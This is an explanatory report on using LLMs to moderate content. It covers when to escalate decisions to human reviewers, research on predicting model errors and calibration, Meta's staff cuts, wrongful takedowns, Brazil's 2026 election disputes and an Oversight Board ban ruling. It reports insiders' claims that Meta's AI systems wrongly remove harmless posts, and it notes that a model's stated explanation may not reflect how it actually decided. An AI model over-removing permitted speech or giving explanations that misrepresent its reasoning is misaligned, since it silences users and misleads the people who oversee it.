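A short calculation combines the chance of a mistake with its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the model's decision is wrong, *e* the chance that a reviewer's decision would be wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong decision, and *r* the cost of a review. If the model's decision takes effect, the expected cost is *pL*. If a reviewer decides instead, the platform pays *r* for the review and still faces an expected cost of *eL* from the reviewer's own mistakes. Escalation is cheaper when

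*pL* > *r* + *eL*, which is the same as *p* > *e* + *r*/*L*.

The platform should therefore send a case to a human reviewer when the model's chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. The example below uses invented prices.

| | Wrongful removal of a post | Wrongful account ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the mistake | $5 | $200 |
| Cost of a review | $1 | $1 |
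| Review cost divided by error cost | 20% | 0.5% |
| Reviewer's chance of error | 5% | 5% |
| Escalate if the model's chance of error exceeds | 25% | 5.5% |

A model that is 90 per cent likely to be right could remove a post by itself but would need a person's approval to ban the account. If a mistake costs a dollar or less, a review is never worth paying for.

The threshold never drops below the reviewer's error rate, however serious the mistake. Once a model errs on fewer than 5 per cent of bans, sending them to reviewers who err on 5 per cent costs money and adds mistakes. People who would let models enforce first can accept the rule and believe that *p* is usually low. The disagreement is then about how often the model is wrong and whether anyone can identify the cases it gets wrong.

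Platforms also have a limited number of reviewers, so they should start with the cases where a review saves the most, which is (*p* − *e*)*L* − *r* per case. Reviewing a $5 removal with a 30 per cent chance of error saves 25 cents on average, while reviewing a $200 ban with an 8 per cent chance of error saves $5. Reviewers should therefore check the ban first, although a queue sorted only by the model's uncertainty would put the removal first.

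The rule depends on accurate estimates, and the cost of an error is the easiest one to get wrong. A platform that counts only its own losses might put the cost of a wrongful ban at $20 instead of $200, which raises the threshold from 5.5 to 10 per cent. The person who lost the account would probably put the cost well above $200.

The reviewer's error rate also varies. If reviewers err on 40 per cent of ambiguous jokes, the threshold for a $5 removal rises to 60 per cent. The rule would then leave the model to decide many of the posts that Huang most wants people to judge. The calculation counts only wrong outcomes and the price of reviews, whereas Huang thinks a considered human decision has value even when nobody can say which outcome is right.

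### Predicting the model's mistakes

To apply the rule, a platform needs an estimate of *p* for each post. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second, much simpler model to estimate it.

The LLM first reads the content and the definition of a category, such as violence, and answers with a single digit: 0 if the content doesn't belong in the category, 1 if it does, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, and 3 if the definition is inconclusive.

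Because the model answers with a single digit, we can measure how close the decision was. An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it calculates the probability of every possible choice. Suppose that for the photograph captioned "someone should burn this place down" the model gives 60 per cent to "1", 30 per cent to "0", 8 per cent to "2" and 2 per cent to "3". The answer is "1", but its probability is only 60 per cent and its lead over "0" is 30 points. Bachar and colleagues also calculate the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. In this example the model is about as undecided as if it were choosing between 2.6 equally likely answers.

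The LLM also outputs a confidence rating, both as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five levels from very low to very high. These ratings are generated text, so they can differ from the probability the model assigns to the digit.

The two inconclusive codes are useful because they call for different responses. If a transcript is missing or a video frame is unclear, the case goes to a senior reviewer. If the rule doesn't cover the case, or regions define the category differently, the policy team should amend the rule. These are the first two sources of difficulty on Huang's list. For the shop post, "2" would have been the best answer, because the decisive fact was an earlier post with the owner's home address, which the LLM may not have seen. Sending every "3" to reviewers would be wasteful, since each might resolve the same gap in the rule differently. But the models used these codes in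 fewer than 5 per cent of cases, so most difficult cases have to be identified by the other signals.

The second model uses all these signals, but not the post itself, to estimate the probability that the LLM's answer is correct. Because many of the signals overlap, Bachar and colleagues used ridge regression, which weights each signal, keeps the weights small, and adds up the results. They trained it on LLM answers they had already marked right or wrong.

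In the last step, the LLM's decision stands if its estimated probability of being correct reaches a threshold, and otherwise the case goes to a person. The researchers tried thresholds between 35 and 70 per cent on data they had set aside and kept the one with the lowest cost, which was usually close to 50 per cent.

They also had the models write out three steps of reasoning before answering. This made the models more confident without making their confidence more reliable, and the researchers left it out of their main results. One likely explanation is that once a model has written an argument for an answer, it gives that answer a high probability whether or not the argument is good.

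### Results on text and video

Bachar and colleagues tested seven LLMs on 1,680 English texts that OpenAI had published with labels for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. They tested nine LLMs on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, labelled for death, injury and military conflict, for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, and for children's content. All the models came from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families and were released in 2024 or 2025.

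The second model was compared with simpler methods that rely on a single signal, such as the probability of the LLM's top answer or its lead over the second answer. Each method was scored by how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong decision as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. On the texts, the second model beat the best single signal for all seven LLMs, but the margin varied widely. For gpt-4o-mini, the score rose from 84 per cent with the best single signal to 93 per cent with the second model, while for gpt-4o it stayed at about 91 per cent.

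The video results were weaker. The score improved for only three of the nine LLMs, and for gemini-2.5-flash-lite it fell from 75 to 68 per cent. Videos may be harder because the evidence is spread over images, speech and text in many languages. The second model also had only about 800 training examples for videos, compared with 3,500 for texts, so more data might help.

The need for training examples also makes rules slower to change. The second model has learned from mistakes made under the old wording, so the platform would have to mark a new set of decisions to find out whether that model's estimates still hold. It would have to do the same whenever it changed the LLM.

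### Checking the cost claim

On the text dataset, Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $127 for always trusting gpt-4o-mini, $132 for the best single signal, and $38 for their method. The $38 depends on an unusual formula, which adds the cost of every error the system missed and every review, then subtracts the cost of each error a reviewer caught. This counts the saving from each caught error twice, because the cost of missed errors already excludes it.

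The study describes the result as a cost relative to always trusting the LLM. To make that comparison, the formula would have to take the plain cost of missed errors and reviews and subtract the whole $127. It does neither, so its result is hard to interpret as an amount anyone would pay.

The plain total can be calculated from the published figures. The test set contained 150 errors, the system escalated 148 cases, and a review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. The calculation below is this reference's own and does not appear in the study.

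| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one error | $127 ÷ 150 | $0.85 |
| Cost of one review | 0.64 × $0.85 | $0.54 |
| Cost of all reviews | 148 × $0.54 | $80 |
| Errors caught, if the formula gives $38 | ($127 + $80 − $38) ÷ (2 × $0.85) | about 100 |
| Errors missed | 150 − 100 | about 50 |
| Cost of missed errors | 50 × $0.85 | $42 |
| Plain total | $80 + $42 | roughly $122 |

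By this count, the method saves about $5 of the $127, or 4 per cent, rather than the 70 per cent found by comparing $38 with $127. The total could not have been $38, because the reviews alone cost $80. Even a perfect system that escalated all 150 errors and nothing else would have cost about $81.

For the other six LLMs tested on texts, the same arithmetic gives plain totals from about $128 to $164, so none saves money compared with always trusting the LLM. On the videos, where always trusting the LLM costs $42, the totals run from about $42 to $64. These figures depend on rounded inputs and could be off by a dollar or so.

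The saving is small because the escalated decisions were wrong barely often enough to justify review. At these prices, a review is worth paying for only if the LLM's chance of error is above 64 per cent, assuming that the reviewer is always right. About 100 of the 148 escalated decisions, or 68 per cent, were wrong. Under the printed formula, the break-even point is only 32 per cent. The researchers chose their threshold to minimise that formula, so the system probably escalated too many cases. A threshold chosen to minimise the plain total should save more.

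The second model still finds errors better than the single signals do. With gpt-4o-mini, the best single signal needed 331 reviews to catch about 103 errors, at a plain total of about $219. The second model caught nearly as many with fewer than half the reviews.

The study also includes a check of how the cost changes with the price of a review, but this check has its own problems. Under the formula, the cost must rise with the price of a review. But as that price goes from 0.4 to 0.64 to 0.9 times the cost of an error, the published costs for gpt-4o-mini go from 78 to 38 to 178. The first and last values apparently come from a different calculation or contain a mistake. The researchers have released their code, so someone else could find out.

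Like the break-even figure above, the study's cost model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they got 5 per cent of the 148 escalated cases wrong, the roughly seven extra errors would add about $6 and raise the plain total to about $129, slightly more than the cost of always trusting the LLM. Seven of the nine authors list an affiliation with Zefr, a moderation vendor that could benefit from the finding, which is another reason to replicate the study independently.

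Escalation can still be worthwhile when errors do more harm. The researchers based the cost of an error on the customers a business would lose. That came to less than a dollar, and a review cost more than half as much, so escalation could save little. If each of the 100 caught errors had been a $200 wrongful ban, $80 of reviews would have prevented $20,000 of harm.

### How reliable is a model's confidence?

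In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested the confidence estimates of six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven public safety datasets. About half of the items were harmful. All six models were overconfident.

Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct on average. Hu used temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the model's odds by a single number, chosen for each model using examples with known answers. The number was 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 9 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a confidence of 99 per cent becomes about 85 per cent for the first model and about 62 per cent for the second. The correction cut the calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of its original size, depending on the model.

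The correction lowers all of a model's confidence scores by the same formula, so it doesn't change their order. A platform that can review half of its cases will send the same half to reviewers with or without the correction. If the model is as confident about its mistakes as about its correct decisions, the correction won't help to find the mistakes. Hu measured this by assuming that people would review the half of the decisions in which the model was least confident, and counting the errors in the half that stayed automated.

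| Model | Error rate, all decisions | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |

OLMo was among the best-calibrated models in the test before any correction, yet a quarter of its most confident decisions were wrong. Good calibration is therefore not enough on its own for escalation to work.

Gemma's error rate of 8.4 per cent in its confident half is well under the 25 per cent threshold calculated earlier for a $5 removal, so the model could handle typical removals in that half without human review. But the rate is over the 5.5 per cent threshold for a $200 ban, so a person should check even the bans in that half, unless the platform can pick out a smaller group with fewer errors. The comparison is rough, because far less than half of the content on a real platform is harmful, and these are small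 models that are no longer new.

Platforms may also lack access to token probabilities, which identified errors better than stated confidence did for all six models. Bachar and colleagues also found that removing the signals based on these probabilities usually reduced their second model's performance most. But OpenAI's interface for gpt-5.4-mini, a newer reasoning model, hides token probabilities, so Hu could record only its stated confidence. A platform that buys its LLM from another company may therefore be unable to use the full method, whereas Meta can presumably get the probabilities from its own model, Muse Spark.

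Reasoning may harm calibration less than the earlier result suggests. Hu also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering. Its calibration error was 0.11, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary version. Training a model to reason may affect calibration differently from asking an ordinary model to write out its steps, although one pair of models is not much evidence.

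In the most recent test, Yadav asked 14 leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for the probability that a comment was toxic. Their stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 5 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model (calibration errors of 0.05 to 0.19). The test used only 56 comments, too few to rank the models. But errors of this size would matter a great deal if they also occurred in decisions about bans. A model whose stated chance of error is 3 per cent when the true figure is 8 would ban accounts that a reviewer should have seen.

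### Disputed posts and costly mistakes

A platform might escalate a post because people disagree about it, or because a mistake would have serious consequences. Yadav found that these two reasons require different signals, so the model's confidence can't serve for both. The main test used the inexpensive commercial model mentioned above and 142,658 public comments, each labeled with the share of human raters who considered it toxic.

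The model's confidence did slightly worse than chance at identifying the comments that divided the raters, partly because the model was often very confident about sarcasm. It gave one sarcastic remark about the victims of a shooting a 96 per cent probability of being toxic, although only 30 per cent of raters called it toxic. It worked better to ask the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat, an insult or an attack on someone's identity, and measure how undecided the answers were. Given one of the most disputed comments and one of the others, this method identified the disputed one 75 per cent of the time. That figure fell to 52 per cent on hate speech from another platform, so the method would need new questions for each kind of rule.

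The six questions were no better than random escalation at reducing costs. The reason lies in the costs Yadav assigned: 5 units for a missed violation, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review. The calculation treats the share of raters who call a comment toxic as the probability that it breaks the rule.

If half of the raters call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a review, so there is nothing to gain from asking a person. If one in six raters calls it toxic, leaving it up and removing it both have an expected cost of about 0.83, and a review saves 0.33. With these costs, the platform should escalate comments that between 10 and 50 per cent of raters find toxic. It would remove the most evenly disputed comments without review, although Huang would send many of them to an expert. A platform that wants both to minimise costs and to have experts review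 disputed comments needs a separate signal for those comments and has to set aside reviewers' time for them.

Using the model's confidence to choose comments for review helped reduce costs, but mostly by luck. When the model reported a 50 per cent probability that a comment was toxic, only about 24 per cent of raters on average called it toxic. That is close to one in six, the proportion at which a review saves the most. With other prices, or without the model's overconfidence, the most uncertain comments might not be the ones most worth reviewing. Yadav recommends correcting the probabilities first and then calculating the expected cost of each decision directly, much as the rule above does.

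A model's confidence scores can also be less reliable for some groups of users than for others. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes a test in which a moderation system receives the same content in plain English and in a version that mixes languages. If the two decisions differ, the case goes to a person. This could catch mistakes that a confidence score misses, because a model can give contradictory answers with equal confidence. But a live platform usually has only the version the user wrote, so it would have to produce the other one.

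With such a check, people who mix languages would probably have more of their posts sent to reviewers and might wait longer for a decision. Without it, the model might misjudge their posts with high confidence and so never escalate them. Huang argues that even a system with 99.99 per cent accuracy would be worrying if its few errors fell mostly on gay and transgender people or racial minorities. A threshold that minimises total cost does not prevent this, so a platform would have to compare error rates between groups, including for the decisions the model made alone.

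## The case for keeping people in the decision

Under the escalation rule, a reviewer is a more expensive way to get an answer, worth paying for only where the model is likely to be wrong. Some researchers and some Meta employees think this overlooks much of what moderators do. They see moderation as judging what somebody meant, and think a model trained on past decisions can do only part of that.

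Supporters of keeping people in the decision make three arguments. First, a post's meaning depends on context, time and intention, which a model may not know. Second, communities make their rules partly by arguing over cases, and may stop arguing once a model decides them. Third, somebody should be answerable for decisions about political speech. Better models would weaken the first argument, but the other two would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

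### Context, time and intention

The meaning of a post can depend on who wrote it and when. "Someone should burn this place down" looks like a threat when a stranger writes it under a photograph of a shop, but it is a complaint when the shop's owner writes it on the day the pipes burst for the third time. "See you at the shop on Saturday" is normally an invitation, but after two nights of rioting in the same street it may be a call to loot the shop. A model trained a year earlier, on thousands of harmless uses of the sentence, would probably leave the post up.

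Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that an LLM's decisions are based on a "warped mirror of past language", while moderators have to judge language as people use it now. Meta's systems may have a second source of this problem, because the company trained them partly on its reviewers' old decisions. If those reviewers regularly misread a phrase, the systems may have learned to make the same mistake.

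Software has made this kind of mistake at Meta before. *Meta's moderators can't agree on how to deal with harmful content* (2023), a Verge item about a Wall Street Journal report, says that automated systems mistranslated harmless Arabic references to Palestinians and that Meta treated the errors internally as an emergency. Meta has also said it was working to send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the relevant dialect, according to Hamit (2026), in *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content*. The company evidently thought these reviewers would understand some posts better than the people or software that had been judging them.

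But reviewers often lack context too. A reviewer who has to get through 800 posts in an eight-hour shift has 36 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read the thread, let alone look up the recent local events behind it. A former Facebook moderator in Austin told The New Republic that the job was "a very entry-level position", in which most people came from retail or food service and applied "really specific rules". Such work involves much less careful interpretation than critics of automation have in mind.

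Reviewers and their managers also disagree with one another. The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's teams differed during the war between Israel and Hamas over how to apply the rules, and to whom. Training can also affect how reviewers label posts. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported a higher prevalence of nudity and graphic violence on both Facebook and Instagram, based on samples that people had labelled. It attributed the rise largely to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked, according to Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts*. If that is right, much of the rise came from a change in what reviewers counted as a violation.

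A platform can also give a model more context, such as the earlier post with the owner's address that settled the shop case. A hurried reviewer might have missed that post. Users can supply context too. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* recommends letting them give explanations on appeal, such as that a post was satire or condemned what it showed, because human and AI moderators can both miss this.

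The argument from context is therefore mostly an argument for giving better information to whoever decides, whether a person or a model. A platform does still need people who speak the language and follow local events, because somebody has to notice that a phrase has changed its meaning before anyone can add the new meaning to the model's instructions. Those people don't have to decide on every post that uses the phrase.

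### Rules made by arguing over cases

Neumann and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens to a community when a model applies its rules. Their paper, written for a German conference on human-computer interaction in 2026, draws on earlier research, not a new experiment, to examine "policy-as-prompt" moderation, which means giving a general-purpose LLM the written policy as its instruction. They argue that a written instruction would not fully control what a model does, even if problems such as bias and poor performance outside English became negligible as models improved, as they note people expect.

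One reason to keep people in the decision is that the model's developer also gives it instructions, and the model is supposed to follow the moderator's only where they are compatible with the developer's. Suppose a forum for drug users allows members to discuss safe doses, but the developer has told the model to discourage any talk of drug use. The model might flag posts that the forum's rules explicitly permit, and the volunteers who run the forum might never learn why. A company that builds its own model, as Meta does, sets more of these instructions itself.

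The researchers also worry that understanding gets lost when people turn a policy into a prompt. On a large platform, specialists draft a rule, then test and adjust it with moderators and outside experts, and all of them come to understand what it is for. With policy-as-prompt, they have to put that understanding into a text for a model, which may not interpret the words as they intended.

Some consequences apply only to communities run by volunteers, because there the same people write and apply the rules. Imagine a hiking forum that bans advertising. A member posts a link to a free trail map on her own website, which also sells guidebooks. One moderator wants to remove the link, but another thinks the map is what the forum is for. After arguing about it, they agree to allow free maps if the post doesn't mention the books, and they add this to the rules. If a model had removed the link,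 the forum might still have the old rule, and nobody would have discovered that the moderators disagreed about it.

Neumann and colleagues expect volunteers to lose expertise if they stop handling such cases, which would make them worse at revising the rules later. Moderators might keep the prompt secret so members can't find ways around it, but then members couldn't see the instructions that govern them. Moderators might also reword rules to suit the model, which would limit the forum to rules the model can apply. These predictions are plausible, but the paper gives no example of a community where they came true.

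The argument applies less to Facebook, where contractors apply rules that other people write. An Austin moderator who disagreed with a rule could not quickly change it. Reviewers can still bring difficult cases to the policy team, so a platform that replaces its reviewers needs another way to find those cases.

Volunteers could also use a model without giving up their arguments. Their time is limited, and many would gladly let software delete spam if that left more time for the trail map. Moderators can also compare the model's decisions on old cases with their own, as OpenAI's policy experts did, and any disagreements can even start an argument.

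Neumann and colleagues conclude that LLMs should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation, because a model cannot take responsibility for what it does. That conclusion is broader than their argument supports. A spam filter cannot take responsibility either, yet few moderators want to approve each deletion it makes. Moderators can still be responsible for choosing the filter, checking its results and correcting its mistakes. The case for involving a person in each decision is stronger for disputes like the one about the map, where the decision also settles what the rule should be.

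### Warnings from inside Meta

In November 2026 several Meta employees told the Guardian, on condition of anonymity, that the company was replacing people it still needed. One of them said layoffs had left content moderation with "skeleton teams", and that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's report, adds that the employee had several times tried to raise a problem with a moderation team and found that the whole team no longer existed. Meta was cutting both low-paid contractors, in Kenya for example, and full-time staff who handled the more complex cases.

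The employees said that the AI systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and frequently remove content that should stay up. Because the systems work much faster than people, a single flaw can affect many more users. Users who want a decision reversed have trouble finding anyone to do it, even if they have a contact inside the company. Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes between EU users and platforms, has had similar difficulties. Meta sent it the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases about account bans, according to MyJoyOnline's *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans*.

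These employees are better placed than outsiders to know what has changed, but they may also fear for their jobs. Accounts of the Guardian's report give no error rate for any language. An insider had told the Financial Times in June that the models removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight, according to The Decoder. The two newspapers' reports agree, but they may share sources. Meta responded to the Guardian with averages from its own tests, which also don't show how the systems perform in Portuguese or Arabic.

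Meta also introduced the models and laid off staff at the same time, so the employees' accounts cannot separate the effects of the two. If a user can't reach anyone after a wrongful removal, the main cause may be that the people who used to help are gone. Staff were warning about job cuts in 2023, before LLMs took over much of this work. *As Meta keeps cutting jobs, some warn misinformation could surge*, published in The Spokesman-Review, reports that current and former employees said full-time trust and safety workers played a critical role in Meta's response to complex political and cultural situations. If Meta had kept those teams when it introduced the models, it might have made fewer mistakes, or at least had more people to correct them.

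### Counting takedowns

The employees thought AI had contributed to a wave of account takedowns recorded by Repro Uncensored, an organisation that tracks online censorship. Știrile ProTV reports that the organisation counted 210 incidents on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) cites a more detailed breakdown from the website Tech Times, in which the 657 incidents occurred in 44 countries and on several platforms, with 514 on Meta's. Even at 514 incidents, the monthly rate in the first half of 2026 was almost five times that of 2025.

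Repro Uncensored collects the cases through an online form called "Report an Incident", so they aren't a random sample of Meta's decisions, and it describes them on its website as a selection rather than a full list. It also publishes documentation from other groups. Its *Not Your Muse* page mentions a wave of restrictions, recorded by Turkish organisations, that hit about 120 LGBTQI+ and feminist accounts on several platforms from 19 June 2026. If the half-year count includes each of those accounts, they make up nearly a fifth of it.

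The number of reports can rise because more people know about the form. The Guardian covered the organisation's work in December 2025, and many people who had lost accounts probably learned about it that way. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group that collects reports in a similar way, warns in its *Quarterly Report* for April to June 2026 that a sharp drop in June may reflect changes in reporting, and not necessarily fewer violations of users' rights.

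Repro Uncensored may also have begun to count more kinds of cases. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported in December 2025 that the 210 incidents, up from 81 in 2024, were removals and severe restrictions affecting groups that work on gender, health and justice. Repro Uncensored's more recent cases include journalists and political figures in Albania. If the 2026 count covers a wider range of accounts, it would have risen even if nothing had changed at Meta.

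Even a real increase in takedowns could have other causes, such as people misusing the complaints system. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists' pages through false copyright claims* (2026) describes a case in which someone apparently set up fake email accounts, claimed copyright in material the Bangladeshi archivists had published themselves, and got Meta to remove it. Repro Uncensored has documented around 100 cases of coordinated targeting in Albania since late August, also involving copyright claims. Those cases came too late for the half-year count, but they show how a few hostile people can produce a cluster of takedowns.

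Governments can also cause a jump in enforcement totals. In India, Meta restricted 5.44 million posts and other items under local law in the first half of 2026, about 131 times as many as in the previous six months, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026). New rules had cut the time for obeying a government takedown notice from 36 hours to two. The figure covers blocked items rather than disabled accounts, but anyone who saw only the totals might have blamed Meta's new AI systems.

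The timing doesn't fit neatly either, because the wave of takedowns that the Guardian reported in 2025 began in October, five months before Meta announced its new systems. The company had been experimenting with LLMs by then, though. Meta said it had restored more than half of the accounts in question and that some suspensions had been errors, according to Cooperativa's *Más de 50 organizaciones denuncian ola de censura en plataformas de Meta* (2025). 7amleh's records go back further, with 3,520 cases received between 2021 and 2025. Hamit reports that Meta left nearly half of the group's 2,828 appeals unanswered.

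Repro Uncensored's figures are still useful as a set of cases to investigate. Of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, only 98 have a documented response, and Infobae notes that nobody knows whether a person wrote those responses. To find out what AI contributed, an investigator would need Meta to disclose whether a human reviewer, a classifier or an LLM made each decision. The employees said that Meta combines LLMs with older algorithms and that even they find the system opaque.

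### Political speech and Brazil's election

When a platform restricts a candidate, it changes what voters see, so voters can reasonably ask who made the decision and why. A human reviewer can explain their reasoning, in court if necessary. A model can also produce an explanation, but it may not describe how the model reached its decision. One employee told the Guardian that AI gives Meta "plausible deniability" for controversial decisions about political content. Employees also said they could not rule out political considerations in the system's design.

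This concern arose in Brazil's October 2026 presidential election, in which President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva sought re-election against Senator Flávio Bolsonaro. Lula's campaign accused Meta of a series of unexplained faults that raised a "strong suspicion" of interference on Bolsonaro's behalf, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Campanha de Lula acusa Meta de tentativa de interferência nas eleições* (2026). The campaign also complained that Bolsonaro's page had almost three times as much engagement as Lula's with fewer followers, but more active supporters could also explain the difference.

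Brazilian newspapers confirm that several of the faults occurred, but the explanations come from Meta. The table draws on O Dia's *Falha técnica no Instagram faz perfil de Lula e outros políticos sumirem* (2025), Estado de Minas' *Meta nega interferência política na eleição e diz que "não toma partido"* (2026) and Jornal do Commercio's *Meta admite falhas na campanha de Lula, mas nega interferência nas eleições* (2026).

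| Date | What happened | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Lula's profile disappeared from Instagram's search for part of a morning | A technical fault |
| 23 September 2026 | Meta disabled the campaign's advertising account for just over an hour | An anti-fraud check mistook an advertisement for an attempt to impersonate a government programme |
| 7 October 2026 | View counts froze or showed wrong numbers for about five hours | A global fault that affected creators in more than 100 countries |
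| 9 October 2026 | The campaign could not pay to promote its existing Instagram posts for almost 24 hours | A faulty code update that affected thousands of advertisers |

Only the 23 September decision was enforcement. In these reports, Meta did not say whether an LLM, an older classifier or a person had misjudged the advertisement. The December fault is weak evidence of favouritism, because O Dia found that it also hid several politicians on the right, including Flávio Bolsonaro himself.

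The episode of 9 October looks worse. Sampi's *Meta admite que contas de Lula foram prejudicadas por restrições* (2026) reports that a Meta employee, in internal messages, described Lula's account as "limited" compared with Bolsonaro's. Jornal do Commercio credits the story to the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo. In the same messages, employees asked for the problem to be treated urgently and complained that engineers in the United States were too relaxed about it. That suggests neglect more than sabotage, though a few messages aren't enough to establish whether the systems were biased in other ways.

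Ordinary users' complaints have more to do with moderation. Before the first round of voting, Instagram blocked a post in Brazil in which the writer Marcelo Moutinho recalled the election of 1989, when he was 17. According to Gazeta's *'Ninguém deveria perder o direito de se manifestar'*, a BBC News Brasil report, the notice cited electoral rules without specifying which one applied. Moutinho found no way to contest the decision, and the post returned only after the vote. CTRL+Z, a Brazilian group that monitors technology companies, collected more than 1,000 such reports. Some were about political posts that Instagram had removed under rules against the sexual exploitation of children. The group considers these removals plain moderation errors.

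Most of these reports came from Lula's supporters, and a smaller number concerned posts against him. Because CTRL+Z relied on reports, it can't determine whether Meta restricted one side more often or that side was more likely to complain. Meta questioned how the group had selected its cases. Brazil's official consumer complaints website received 73,300 complaints from January to September 2026 that Facebook and Instagram accounts had been wrongly suspended, according to Sampi's *Reclamações contra Meta por bloqueios crescem 585% em 2026* (2026). The reported increase of 585 per cent implies about 10,700 in all of 2025. These complaints cover all kinds of users, and nobody has established how many of the suspensions were mistakes or which ones AI had decided.

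Meta says that it takes no side in elections and applies its rules equally to everyone. It attributed most account removals in Brazil to court orders and electoral regulations, according to Știrile ProTV, and argued that strict rules on platforms' liability encourage excessive enforcement. A company that risks a penalty for leaving up an illegal campaign post has good reason to block doubtful ones, which may well explain a case like Moutinho's, but not why he had no way to object.

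Putting a reviewer in charge would not necessarily make Meta more accountable. Users rarely learn who reviewed their posts, and reviewers have political opinions too. Meta is responsible for its decisions whether a person or a model makes them. On 16 October Brazil's electoral court unanimously upheld an order that barred Meta from limiting the reach of political content about the presidential candidates, with a fine of 500,000 reais for each day it disobeyed. The court could hold Meta to that order without knowing whether a person or a model had made each decision.

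A model might be easier to check for bias. An auditor could take 1,000 posts, swap the candidates' names and see whether the model's decisions changed, which is much harder with thousands of reviewers. But Meta would have to give the auditor access. Caio Vieira Machado, a lawyer and researcher at Harvard, told BBC News Brasil that outsiders have few ways to verify platforms' decisions and that, if a company is biased, "we have no way of knowing".

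Until outsiders can run such tests, a good argument exists for having a person approve any restriction on a candidate's account. A country has few such accounts, so the reviews would cost little. Someone who knew that the advertisements belonged to the president's campaign would probably have asked a colleague before disabling the account. Platforms could not afford the same protection for every political post by an ordinary user. In Moutinho's case, it would have been enough for somebody to read his complaint before the vote.

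## The case for putting due process first

Instagram did not tell Marcelo Moutinho which electoral rule his post had broken, and he found no way to object. He could have made the same complaint if a human reviewer had removed the post. Some people who study or work in moderation therefore care less about how much a model decides than about due process, which requires the platform to give the people it acts against a clear rule, notice of the decision, reasons for it, and an appeal that can change the result.

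In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, who are members of the Integrity Institute, a group of trust-and-safety professionals, describe platforms as "faceless bureaucracies" whose unexplained decisions leave users feeling powerless. Replacing a model with a human reviewer would not help much if the user still got no explanation. On this view, a platform could let a model disable accounts by itself, as long as the platform tells users why and a person considers their appeals. The Oversight Board took a similar position in June 2026, in a case where people had made the most important decisions.

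### A justified ban that came late

The Oversight Board had ruled on individual pieces of content but never on a permanent account ban. Meta referred one to it as a pilot, which led to *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, published on 4 June 2026.

The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and a third used a sexual slur against her. Meta also sent the Board two posts about other people, one with an anti-gay slur and one with a sexual photograph of a couple on public transport. Meta had permanently disabled the account in 2025 because of the two bullseye threats, and noted that the account was already close to the number of violations that leads to a ban.

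The Board upheld the ban. It considered the bullseyes credible threats to shoot the journalist and encouragement for others to do so. In earlier cases it had accepted that political speech can include figurative threats, but it found nothing figurative in these posts and no contribution to public debate that could justify leaving them up. The Board counted the account's large following against its owner, because more people might act on a threat. Meta had already restricted the account ten times, and its warnings had not worked. The Board concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to protect the journalist.

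The Board was much more critical of the delay. Meta did not review either threat promptly, and the journalist had to complain to Meta employees she knew, who escalated her complaints twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed only the post with the sexual slur. After the second, it identified the threats and disabled the account. The Board noted that a user in her position without such contacts would have had no recourse.

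The Board thought the delay was also unfair to the account's owner, because earlier penalties might have given him a chance to change his behaviour. He had ignored ten restrictions, but they were weak. They only stopped him from broadcasting live, a feature that many people never use and that Instagram reserves for accounts with more than 1,000 followers.

The case is poor evidence for leaving more decisions to people. Meta's internal experts were right to ban the account, but they did so only after an earlier escalation had failed to deal with the threats. A model that read every post from an account with so many violations might have found the bullseyes sooner, so people who want models to enforce first could also cite the case.

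### Unclear rules and missing penalties

Meta disables accounts in two ways. It can ban a user after a single violation if it is serious enough, such as a credible death threat. The Board calls this "one and done". For other violations, Meta may record a strike that expires after a year, and it disables the account when the strikes reach a threshold. Users have to consult several pages to learn this, and the pages conflict. According to one, a user may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes, but according to another it takes ten. Bluesky's report contains a similar contradiction about permanent bans.

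Instagram also has no penalty between a block on live broadcasts and a permanent ban. The Board suggested a read-only period in which the user can see the account but not post. For serious threats with mitigating circumstances, it suggested a long but temporary suspension.

A temporary penalty would also make it easier to justify letting a model act alone. Under the cost rule described earlier, a ban that costs $200 if it is wrongful needs a reviewer when the model's chance of error exceeds 5.5 per cent. If a wrongful two-day suspension costs the user $10, with the same reviewer and the same $1 review, the threshold rises to 15 per cent. The model could then protect the journalist quickly by suspending an account within minutes of its posting a bullseye, and a person could look at the evidence and decide whether to ban the user permanently before the two days are over.

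### What users told the Board

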